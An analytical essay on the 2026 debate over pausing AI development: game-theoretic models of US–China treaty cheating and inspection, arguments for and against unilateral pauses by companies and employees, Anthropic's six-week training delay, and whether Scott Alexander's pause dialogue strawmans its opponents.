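Inspections can change that. Let q be the chance that a cheat is caught in time, after which both countries race. A cheat then gets R with probability q and T the rest of the time, and an honest country gets P. Cheating doesn't pay if:

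P ≥ qR + (1 − q)T

which rearranges to:

q ≥ (T − P) / (T − R)

With the numbers above, inspectors would need to catch at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or half, of all attempts in time.

The answer moves around a good deal if the scores change:

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Racing alone is worth 20 | 78% |
| A race between both is dangerous, worth −10 | 20% |
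| A cheat who is caught keeps a head start, worth 4 | 67% |
| One country is well ahead, so that a race is worth 5 to it | 80% |

The row about a head start matters because a secret project may not be "caught in time." If inspectors find it only after it has made real progress, the cheat has already gained something. If that gain is worth as much as an honest pause, only certain detection is enough to deter cheating, and if it is worth more, even certain detection is not enough.

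The last row counts against the Opponent's argument. A country that expects to win the race loses less if a deal breaks down, so deterring it from cheating is harder. In this example, at least, that country is America, so inspectors should worry more about America than about China. This also gives some support to the Supporter's claim that China has more reason to want a pause because it is behind.

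Besides deterring China from cheating, America has to decide whether to sign while unsure of China's intentions. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all cheating, and that both countries would race without a deal, giving America a payoff of 2. If China complies with the agreement, America gets 6. If China cheats, America gets 2 when the cheating is caught and 0 when it isn't, an average of 1. Signing is therefore better than racing if America thinks the chance that China will comply is more than one in five.

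How much this helps the Supporter depends on how bad it would be to lose. Vance talked about being enslaved. If pausing alone is worth −10 instead of 0, America needs to be at least 60% confident that China will comply. Someone who fears Chinese domination that much can reasonably demand far more from a treaty than someone who expects only a commercial setback.

### When winning is dangerous

If winning the race is itself dangerous, because the winner might lose control of what it has built, T could fall from 10 to 5 while the other scores stay the same. If China pauses, America then scores 6 by pausing too and only 5 by racing. Neither country gains by cheating, so a mutual pause holds even if nobody can detect a violation.

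A mutual pause is still not guaranteed. If China races, America will race too, because racing scores 2 and pausing alone scores 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. With these scores, each country should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Inspections would still be useful, mainly to reassure each country that the other is pausing. A conditional pause would also help, because a country that stops only when its rival stops is never left pausing alone.

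Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published a more careful version of this argument, about competing AI companies, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the scores in the example: a larger benefit from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. The fifth is confidence that the others will cooperate. The China objection is strongest when all five are reversed.

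In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can speed up by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more hostility between them could make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. At the highest level of hostility they normally considered, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, so it has little reason to be careful when it is behind.

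They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rose as teams learned more about each other's capabilities. This is a possible drawback of inspections. If a pause broke down, each country might know exactly how close its rival was, and cutting corners is most tempting in a close race. But their teams were already racing and couldn't agree to stop, so the result doesn't show that inspecting a pause would be harmful.

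Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman applied similar reasoning to the two governments in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argued that the beliefs that might lead America to race for superintelligence, above all that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack first, and a government that rushed might lose control of its own system. They concluded that the two countries face a trust problem more like the stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma.

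An opponent can accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still disagree. A powerful system isn't necessarily uncontrollable, and a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time for safety work before building superintelligence. Alexander's Surgical Pause relied on the same idea, which works better with a lead of two years than with Bessent's three to six months.

The threat of future punishment, a standard way out of the prisoner's dilemma, may not work here. It helps trade agreements survive because the countries involved expect to deal with each other for decades. But if "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump says, a country that cheats successfully may never face punishment. The more decisive a victory would be, the more a treaty has to rely on catching violations early.

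### Why the two camps disagree about winning

Much of the argument therefore depends on T, which the two camps value very differently because they disagree about whether the winner would stay in control. Suppose a safe victory is worth 10 and a disaster −10. If the chance of disaster is 5%, racing alone is worth 9, and a country will be tempted to cheat. At 20%, racing alone is worth 6, the same as a mutual pause, and at 25% it is worth the 5 used above. Two people with the same values and opinion of China could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 25%.

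The people who raise the China objection mostly seem to think the risk is low. Andreessen dismissed the risk as a category error. Trump said "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". Sacks told reporters, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If they are right, the lead is worth having, and it makes sense to worry about who gets it.

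Coxon, by contrast, told interviewers that companies were building a mind at or above the human level "without understanding what it wants", and that racing China could be equally dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think that everyone would die whichever country won. For them T, R and S are equally disastrous, and only a mutual pause avoids the disaster.

Alexander's Supporter never raises this disagreement as a possible explanation. The Supporter could have guessed that the Opponent thinks America can win safely. That would fit Trump, Sacks and Andreessen better than most of the four guesses in the dialogue, and it would have been harder to answer in two sentences.

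Danger changes R as well as T. If two countries racing each other are much more likely to cause a disaster than one country working alone, R could fall below S. America would then do better to stop even if it knew that China would continue, and the Opponent's own comparison would favour a unilateral pause. This holds only if America's withdrawal makes the remaining race safer, perhaps because China would slow down once nobody was chasing it. If China would carry on just as recklessly, America would still face most of the danger after stopping alone, and it would lose its influence.

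## The argument for stopping first, and Alexander's reply

If a race is dangerous enough, it can make sense to drop out even when nobody else will. By the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander thought that many people who worry about AI had adopted this view, and he argued against it in *Against SURA*. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where such people gather, and replies were appearing by 2 November. In the March dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, the Supporter had promised to criticise anyone who wanted a unilateral pause, and Alexander did so at length in the new essay.

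### What Alexander was attacking

According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes, supporters of SURA think that stopping unilaterally and raising awareness is the only ethical course, and have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Alexander divided the position into three demands, all concerning people who take the alignment problem seriously, whom he calls "alignment-pilled".

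- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit those companies. This applies to alignment researchers as well as to the people making models more capable, and to employees who think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not they expect other countries to do the same. His example is a future United States that has become worried about alignment while China races on.

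The Opponent kept shouting about only the last of these demands in March. A person could easily accept one and reject the others. For example, they might think Anthropic's staff should resign but Congress should wait for China.

Alexander then sorted the possible futures into two plans. Plan A is any route to a global pause. He took the name from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, but he used it more broadly. Plan C is the fallback if there is no global pause. In it, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the others, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

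Mowshowitz summarised the argument in terms he hoped Alexander would accept. Plan A is better but probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in a large share of the futures that go well. People should therefore campaign for Plan A while keeping Plan C workable. SURA weakens Plan C by removing the careful companies from the race and the careful employees from the companies.

Suppose three companies are racing and only one of them worries about alignment. If that company stops, one of the other two will still build superintelligence, perhaps a little later. If its worried employees resign instead, the company can replace them with people who worry less. Either way, the people most likely to use a lead for safety work lose that lead.

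Alexander also thought that SURA made even Plan A less likely, and that SURA made sense only to people who held some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is evil in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and bring about a pause.

By the end of October, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander saw a "consensus in favor of SURA" among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities in which worry about AI is common. That claim is surprising after the March essay. As recently as 2025, *AI 132 Part 2: Actively Making It Worse* reported that few of the people worried about AI killing everyone favoured a pause at that time, and that an "especially small percentage (but not zero!)" wanted either Anthropic or the West to stop alone.

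Opinion may have moved quickly over the summer. Alexander had also broadened the group he was describing, since SURA includes people who think researchers should quit and the "almost nobody" of March did not. Neither he nor the Supporter offered a poll, so it is hard to know how much opinion actually changed.

### How good is the fallback?

Mowshowitz thought Alexander's strongest point was the one about the fallback. He agreed that the world should prepare for Plan C, but he didn't think it followed that each person should, because a movement can have some members working inside companies and others outside telling the companies to stop. He also thought that many actions help both plans, though not equally. He wrote that an extreme version of SURA could hurt Plan C. He expected reasonable versions to help it slightly, but he wasn't sure whether they would help or hurt.

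The disagreement is partly about numbers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on 30 November, quotes a passage from a new essay by Dario Amodei. In the comments, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argued that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and only about a 60% chance when somebody else does.

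That is true if stopping has no effect on anyone else. Supporters of stopping hope that it will, so the calculation needs one more term. Let p be the chance of a mutual pause if the careful company carries on, and p′ the chance if it stops. Let G be the chance that things go well after a mutual pause, C the chance if the race continues with the careful company in it, and D the chance if the race continues without it. Stopping is better when:

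p′G + (1 − p′)D > pG + (1 − p)C

The table assumes that a mutual pause would go well 95% of the time and has a 10% chance of happening if the company carries on. It gives the chance of a mutual pause that stopping would have to produce to be worthwhile. The 80% and 60% in the top row are RogerDearnaley's, and the other figures are illustrative.

| View of the race | Goes well with the careful company in it | Goes well if the company has stopped | Chance of a mutual pause needed |
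|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company matters a lot | 80% | 60% | 61% |
| The race is nearly hopeless for everyone | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| The company stops briefly, then rejoins | 80% | 78% | 21% |

In the top row, stopping would have to raise the chance of a mutual pause from 10% to 61%, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. In the middle row, it would only have to raise that chance by two percentage points. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone no matter who builds it loses almost nothing by spoiling Plan C, so it makes sense that such people like SURA. Alexander was right that much of the case for SURA depends on how hopeless alignment is.

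Stopping could also be right even if it had no effect on the chance of a mutual pause, as long as D is higher than C. As with America and China, the remaining race would have to become safer once the company left. The belief that racing uses up time would support this, since rivals with one fewer competitor might hurry less.

Few people who study AI seem to think the outlook is as bad as in the middle row. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published in mid-October, about two weeks before *Against SURA*, cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is alarming, but far from 90%. RogerDearnaley wrote that Amodei had repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15 to 25%.

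Plan C may still be worse than Alexander needs, because it depends on having a lead long enough for useful safety work. In the passage StanislavKrym posted, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single careful company would therefore have a few months for safety work. If all the American companies paused together, they might have up to a year.

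A year may not be enough. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He did not think anyone was within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping the research. If he is right, Plan C is unlikely to work, though it could still be the best option left if Plan A fails.

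### Whether Plan C is just racing

Vitalik Buterin objected to Plan C on moral grounds, as well as doubting the essay's particular arguments. *Contra Scott on SURA*, which he published on 28 November with "medium confidence in all of this", describes the plan in four steps:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
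3. They turn their whole attention to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up.

Buterin compared this with an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur. He conceded that Alexander's tone was wiser and more careful, but thought the two plans amounted to "basically the exact same thing". In his view, both assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that we are the good guys, and conclude that we should build it before the bad guys do.

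Buterin's deeper complaint was that Alexander had abandoned his own principles. In essays from the 2010s, Alexander had praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric because it is easier to argue well for something true, while violence works equally well whether or not the person using it is right. Buterin took from those essays a rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and he thought Plan C broke it.

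Any company can decide that it is the careful one. If OpenAI, xAI and a Chinese laboratory all adopted Plan C, each would speed up to have time to be careful later, creating the race they all said they were trying to survive. Buterin attributed the change to a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" thinking (finding rules that everyone could accept) to "small-coalition" thinking (making sure that the right few people win).

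*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on Twitter. Alexander wrote that his first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments. His second was for the most alignment-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail. But he had never thought that when an attempt at a fair bargain fails, the next step is to pressure the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

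He gave four comparisons. He thinks both American parties are dishonest, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs. And he hates Twitter but stays on it, because if all the honest people left, bad people would dominate the public square.

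Ben Pace answered on 3 December with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a state races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a rival is secretly doing the same. In a third, a company builds a lethally addictive social network to draw people away from a competitor's lethally addictive one, and plans to fix its own later. Pace asked whether anyone who stopped the worse party in each case would reward the other one.

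Pace found a real weakness in Alexander's comparisons. A careful AI company is building the same kind of thing as a careless one and may lose control of it. Neither a Democratic victory nor the Ukrainian army poses a similar risk of destroying the side it is meant to help. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison because owning them is also dangerous, but a country can keep them for decades without using them, while a company gets no benefit from superintelligence that it never switches on.

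Pace's own comparisons avoid Alexander's problem in a different way. In the Mexican story the reader is the government, and in the nuclear one the reader already has as many weapons as anybody could want. In both, the reader can punish the lesser evil because they are strong enough to stop the greater one. Alexander was asking what to do when nobody has that power. In Pace's last comparison, which is fairer, the reader works on AI safety at a company that has decided to build a doomsday device because it considers its people more upstanding than the competition and slightly smarter about safety. Deciding whether to stay there is hard if the device might turn out to be safe, but easy if it is certain to go off.

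### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving accepted more of Alexander's reasoning than Buterin did, but thought Alexander had directed it against a position few sensible people would defend. Irving called the essay's version of SURA a "strawman" and wrote that Alexander had admitted this deep into the post. Alexander's definition is convenient for him, because it specifies that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues, and he then criticises them for having no fallback.

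In what Irving considered the good version of stopping first, a frontier company, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped work on making its models more capable. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale research on new capabilities as well. It moves the people who did that work to alignment and products instead of firing them. If others don't pause in response, the company starts training again.

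The company would also write its own definition of a pause. Irving thought this would be much easier than defining a coordinated pause, where everyone has to agree on what counts as training or capability research. A company stopping alone can base its definition on its existing teams and projects, which causes less disruption. It would offer to strengthen the definition later to better match what other companies and governments do.

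This harms Plan C much less than SURA would. The company keeps its staff and customers, and may end the pause with better alignment research, but it loses some of its lead and can't regain it by reversing the decision. The bottom row of the table represents a pause of this kind. To be worthwhile, it has to raise the chance of a mutual pause only to 21%. That is still double the starting figure, so the pause needs a fair chance of influencing somebody.

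How far a company would fall behind depends on how long it pauses. American companies are a few months apart, so one of them could stop for six weeks and probably stay in contention, but after a year it would be well behind.

Irving also challenged the idea that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause, which requires nothing of them until rivals sign up. He argued that such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. A company can stop its own training runs without making a judgment about anyone else.

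He is right about keeping such a promise but less clearly right about making one, because a chief executive can announce a conditional pause tomorrow and leave the arguments about evidence for later. That makes the promise easy to get, but may also make it worth little. A limited pause has a similar problem when it ends, because the company has to decide whether a rival that has delayed one model, or a government that has opened talks, counts as following its example. The company might be quick to decide that nobody had followed, since competitors would be gaining on it every week.

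### Whether stopping first brings others in

Irving's plan depends on a claim about how other people would behave, and Alexander and his critics disagree about that claim. Someone can believe that a company has a duty to stop whatever its rivals do, and still expect them to ignore its example. Someone else might see no such duty but favour stopping because it would make a treaty more likely.

The AI Futures Project takes the tactical view and proposes something close to Irving's limited pause, but for the whole United States rather than one company. Lifland wrote that the country should ideally pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then,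 it should go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

It is also a unilateral pause, at least at first, from a group whose best-known plan is for an international agreement. In their scenario *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious regulation at home. By August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were suggesting in *How to pace the US frontier* that it might be good to put domestic rules first.

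They argued that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down somewhat too, even if it wasn't impressed and hadn't agreed to anything. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, and they may also steal American models and methods. An American slowdown would leave them less to copy or steal.

That weakens the Opponent's claim that China would train "faster than ever" during an American pause. But China would have less need to copy as it caught up, so the slowdown would be greatest at the start of a pause and fade as the American lead shrank. The argument therefore supports a short pause better than a long one.

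Chinese officials might suspect that American talk of a treaty was a trick to slow China down. They would have less reason to suspect this if the United States had already stopped its own companies, because stopping would give up some of its lead. But Scott Bessent's argument from the last section implies that a pause could make China less willing to negotiate, since he thinks China is willing to talk only because America is ahead. Both effects could be real. A pause short enough to keep most of the lead would show good faith without giving up much bargaining power, but nobody has tried it, so how China would respond is unknown.

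In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economist Nicholas Decker (2026) sided with Alexander and argued that companies shouldn't stop yet. Because safety takes money and time, he argued, a company can monitor its models closely, or delay when something looks risky, only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker's post carried a recruitment notice from its sponsor, the AI company Mechanize, Inc., and he said his views were entirely independent of the sponsor. Readers may want to bear the sponsorship in mind, although his argument about leads is much the same as Alexander's.

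Decker added that AI had no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. He argued that there aren't enough robots for an AI to survive a catastrophe it had caused, and that training each new model takes so much computing power that a sudden leap is unlikely. He therefore thought a pause now would use up the lead too early. He recalled that OpenAI had declined to release GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, which he now found "rather silly", and predicted that people would one day feel the same about pausing over the models of late 2026.

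If he is right about the three years, waiting is sensible. But he also said that AI could already do billions of dollars of damage through hacking, and anyone unsure about the three years has to weigh pausing too early, which wastes some of a lead, against waiting so long that a pause might not be possible. GPT-2 is also a poor guide, because OpenAI lost very little by being cautious about it, and that caution would have been worth a lot if the danger had been real.

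Decker's last objection was that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until then would never end. This is a fair objection to an open-ended pause, but Irving's pause would end if nobody joined it.

### Whether to quit

A company that stops training drops out of the race, but it usually stays in when an employee resigns. The case for resigning therefore has to rest on the employee's moral wish not to take part, the company's loss of a skilled worker, or the publicity.

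Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the obvious case. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. He announced his resignation on Twitter on 9 September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views by the time Smith (2026) reproduced it a few days later in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

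Mowshowitz headed one part of his reply to Alexander "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". Quitting this way certainly worked as publicity, and Amodei called for a slowdown three days after Coxon's post. But pressure had been building since the employees' letter in July, and Amodei may have been planning his essay before Coxon resigned. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence on what followed, but doesn't show how much.

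Coxon's position is a good reason to distinguish quitting from stopping alone. He left a company that kept training without him, but he hoped for a mutual slowdown. He did what SURA asks employees to do, in support of what Alexander calls Plan A.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended his employer. In a post that Smith also reproduced, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but admitted that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

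The difference between their jobs matters as much as the difference in their opinions. A pretraining researcher helps make models more capable, so his departure slows the race a little, or at least doesn't speed it up. An alignment researcher who leaves may make the next model less safe. Under SURA as Alexander defined it, both should quit. His argument about the fallback is convincing for the alignment researcher, but much less so for someone in Coxon's position, unless Anthropic's lead is so valuable that its capability researchers are indirectly doing safety work.

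Alexander would presumably say that it is, since Plan C needs the careful companies to be ahead. Buterin found this part of Plan C the hardest to accept. It would let almost any job at a careful company count as work on safety.

Decker worried about the effect on the people who stay. He argued that if campaigners make refusing to work for an AI company "a condition of being a decent person", the companies will treat the campaigners' warnings as a ploy and stop listening. He may be right about some executives, but the companies' own staff have issued warnings very like Coxon's, and an employer can't easily dismiss Hubinger as an enemy of AI.

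Enough resignations would amount to a pause, whatever the chief executive wanted. Holly Elmore of PauseAI doubted this in 2025. In a comment that *AI 132 Part 2: Actively Making It Worse* quotes, she said that if the effective altruists at Anthropic wanted it to pause, the company would throw them out and keep going, "but it would be a blow".

### What Anthropic did

Alexander's argument fits Anthropic better than any other company, and during 2026 Anthropic moved both away from a pause and toward a slowdown. Early in the year it dropped its commitment to pause, which angered the San Francisco marchers. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Alexander described as a call to "coordinate to slow AI progress". The word "pace" in the title means slowing development without necessarily stopping it.

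The sequel followed on 30 November. In a passage that Lifland quotes from it, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Amodei's remark in brackets is close to SURA's first demand, that a company stop if it thinks the technology is too dangerous, whatever its rivals do. The remark is weaker than a written policy because Amodei would be the judge of his own beliefs, and he has just said that he believes the opposite. But it suggests that he and SURA's supporters disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about a company's duty.

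Most of Amodei's essay was about legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles he proposed: risk assessments, outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would bind Anthropic and its American competitors but not China, and Lifland complained that Amodei hardly mentioned international coordination.

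In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei also said that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

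Anthropic, whose chief executive considers pausing undesirable, had paused a training run alone, without asking its rivals to do the same. This was a much smaller step than Irving had in mind. Anthropic continued other research and planned to restart the run in January whether or not anyone followed.

Some readers doubted that it was a pause. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a batch of models and was about to use its computing power for the later stages of training anyway. Another answered that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were a cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, one of Irving's recommendations.

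The AI Futures Project estimated how much difference the measures would make. Its model has two milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
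| 60 to 90-day waiting period, as Amodei proposed for the law | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland thought 2 to 3 days was a slight underestimate and stressed that the longer estimates were very uncertain.

The six-week delay gains only a few days, mainly because Anthropic continued its research. Its staff and existing models could keep looking for better methods, and the next training run would benefit from whatever they found. A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. On these estimates, a company that wants more time should worry more about what its current models do before the next big training run than about when that run starts.

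A delay of 2 to 3 days gives little time for alignment research, but it might be more useful as an example, which is how Irving hoped a unilateral pause would work. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz titled a section of his post "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

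## Whether the essay is fair to opponents of a pause

Many of Alexander's readers thought the dialogue fell short of his usual standard, and one commenter called it the worst straw man they had ever read. People on his own side complained too. One reader had joined the march in San Francisco and had been through arguments much like the one in the dialogue. They credited Alexander's blog with helping them out of political polarization in 2016, but thought the new piece would only add to polarization.

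Some complaints were practical. A reader with no strong view on pausing said they couldn't use the essay in a debate because sending it to an opponent would be insulting. Another argued that if about 80% of anti-pause articles follow the Opponent's pattern, as Alexander estimates, the essay risks driving away the people who wrote the other 20%, who are the ones worth talking to.

### The defence

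Some defenders said that real exchanges do go like the essay's dialogue. One claimed that conversations with Marc Andreessen and David Sacks had been almost word for word the same. A reader asked for a recording or transcript and apparently got neither. Another defender pointed to the comment section, where at least three people had sided with the Opponent. A critic replied that two of the three had said they expected China to break an agreement, an explanation the Opponent never gives.

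Other defenders told readers to skip the Opponent's speeches, since the Supporter's contain the real arguments against a pause. One called the piece a steelman (the strongest version of a view you disagree with) inside a straw man. But the Supporter immediately answers each objection he raises, and nobody in the dialogue replies. One critic supplied two of the missing replies, which aren't decisive but which a competent opponent would have made. The first is that if China is losing the race, America has more reason to keep its lead. The second is that someone who wants the benefits of AI soon won't be consoled by red and green lines, just as a driver in a hurry won't be consoled by a long stop to fit more airbags.

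Many readers responded to the piece as if it were a case for pausing. Several wrote that the Opponent was right. One of them compared a mutual pause to a plan to end global warming by having everyone on Earth jump at once to shift the planet's orbit, and argued that a sensible listener wouldn't discuss when to jump, because the plan can't work. On this view, the Opponent ignores the word "mutual" because a mutual pause is so obviously impossible that anyone who proposes one is really proposing that America pause alone.

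That is the most charitable reading of the Opponent, and it probably fits some real people, but it doesn't fit the character Alexander wrote. When the Supporter asks in the Astral Codex Ten post whether the worry is that China would refuse, the Opponent replies, "No, my problem is that you want to unilaterally pause". People who do think a deal is impossible could shorten the debate by saying so.

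Alexander replied to some critics that strawmanning would have meant presenting the argument in his essay as the only possible one, whereas he had tried to show that others existed and that the debate had got stuck before reaching them. One reader offered two other arguments, that today's models seem much closer to human values than people once feared and that people whom advanced AI might have saved would die during a delay. Alexander agreed that this was "the actual good position", but said that the public debate consisted mostly of false claims about unilateral pauses.

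He also thought the joking "Every" in his title was fair for something 80% true. The comparison with *Every Bay Area House Party* supports his case less than he thought. In the sequel, *Another Bay Area House Party*, the narrator goes to a party against his better judgment and meets someone whose name is "statistically likely to be Michael or David". Alexander is laughing at his own social circle, himself included. In the pause dialogue, only the other side looks foolish, so readers on that side had less reason to take the title as a joke.

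### Straw men and weak men

One commenter wanted to hold Alexander to what he had written about this kind of unfairness in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014). That essay defines a straw man as a terrible argument that nobody really holds, invented because it is easy to defeat. A weak man is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people do hold, brought to prominence for the same reason. Alexander's example was an atheist who attacks religion by attacking the Westboro Baptist Church, a tiny group known for picketing funerals. The church exists, so it isn't a straw man, but the atheist has still chosen too easy a target.

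The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin had already described the problem in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), which added a second form to the familiar one. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises the two forms as misrepresenting an opponent's argument, and choosing a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresenting the strength of the opposition or the state of the debate. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) points out that the second form, the weak man, can rest on a "scrupulously accurate" account of what somebody said.

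The Opponent is a straw man if nobody argues that way, and a weak man if only a few unrepresentative people do. Alexander's defence depends on his 80% figure. If it is right, the Opponent is neither by his 2014 definition, because most of the other side takes that position.

Even then, the philosophers' version might still apply to him. Suppose that 80 of 100 critics misunderstand the proposal and 20 have good objections. A satire about the 80 would portray the typical critic accurately, so it would be fair as a complaint about public debate. But it would be unfair as a reason to support a pause, because it would understate the case against one. Alexander said he meant the essay as a complaint about public debate, but he also gave the Supporter several speeches in favour of a pause and no competent opponent to answer them. It's understandable that readers also took it as an argument for a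 pause.

Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, list a third form, the hollow man. According to *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a hollow man doesn't represent anyone's actual argument. The Opponent comes uncomfortably close to being one. The Supporter demands names from the other side, but the essay doesn't name or quote anyone who argues like the Opponent. This seems to be the essay's least defensible feature, and Alexander could have fixed it by linking to one real example.

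In the 2014 essay, Alexander also predicted that people who see a weak man's terrible argument defeated will be more likely to doubt the idea behind it, even if they later hear much better arguments. He called this the inoculation effect. Someone who has laughed at the Opponent may be slower to listen when a careful critic explains how China could cheat. Alexander also expected the careful members of a group to feel obliged to defend the careless ones, because the attack would hurt them all. Something like this happened under his own post. Readers with detailed objections to a treaty spent their time protesting about the Opponent, and one wrote that they now regarded supporters of a pause with more suspicion.

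But the same essay also contains a defense of Alexander. He wrote that if the Westboro Baptist Church really is throwing bricks through your window, you are entitled to complain, even though your complaint will unfairly embarrass other religious people. By his own account, he kept reading articles that misrepresented what most advocates of a pause wanted, so he was entitled to complain too.

The Opponent is also attacking a weak man. If nobody wanted America to stop alone, the Opponent's target would be a straw man, as Alexander implies. But a few people do think it would help. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has written that she personally thinks unilateral pauses would make the world safer than no pause, though she is careful to distinguish this from her organisation's position. A PauseAI volunteer said much the same in the comments on the dialogue, adding that a global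 treaty was still necessary. So anyone who took up the Supporter's challenge could have found a name by scrolling down. (In November, Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander himself of attacking a straw man, in his essay against stopping first.)

### What "won't pause" can mean

Aikin and Casey write that the only way to detect a straw man is to know what the correct representation would be. Judging Alexander's essay therefore requires knowing what opponents of a pause usually say, which is hard to establish because the most common sentence in the debate has two meanings.

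Scott Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" can be read in two ways. He might mean that China would carry on if America stopped. The Supporter's reply, that both countries would stop, completely answers this objection to a unilateral pause. Or he might mean that China would turn down an agreement, or sign one and break it. Answering this objection to a mutual pause takes evidence about the Chinese government and about inspections. The second reading is more natural for Bessent, who was dealing with the Chinese government over AI at the time. A senator who had never heard of a proposed treaty could use the same words and mean the first.

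Just after the Supporter asks about cheating, the Opponent announces a flaw in the plan: "our enemies won't pause!" Quoted alone, those words would be a reasonable answer to the question and would make the Opponent sound like a sensible critic. Only the previous sentence, about what would happen "if America paused", shows that the Opponent is still talking about America stopping alone.

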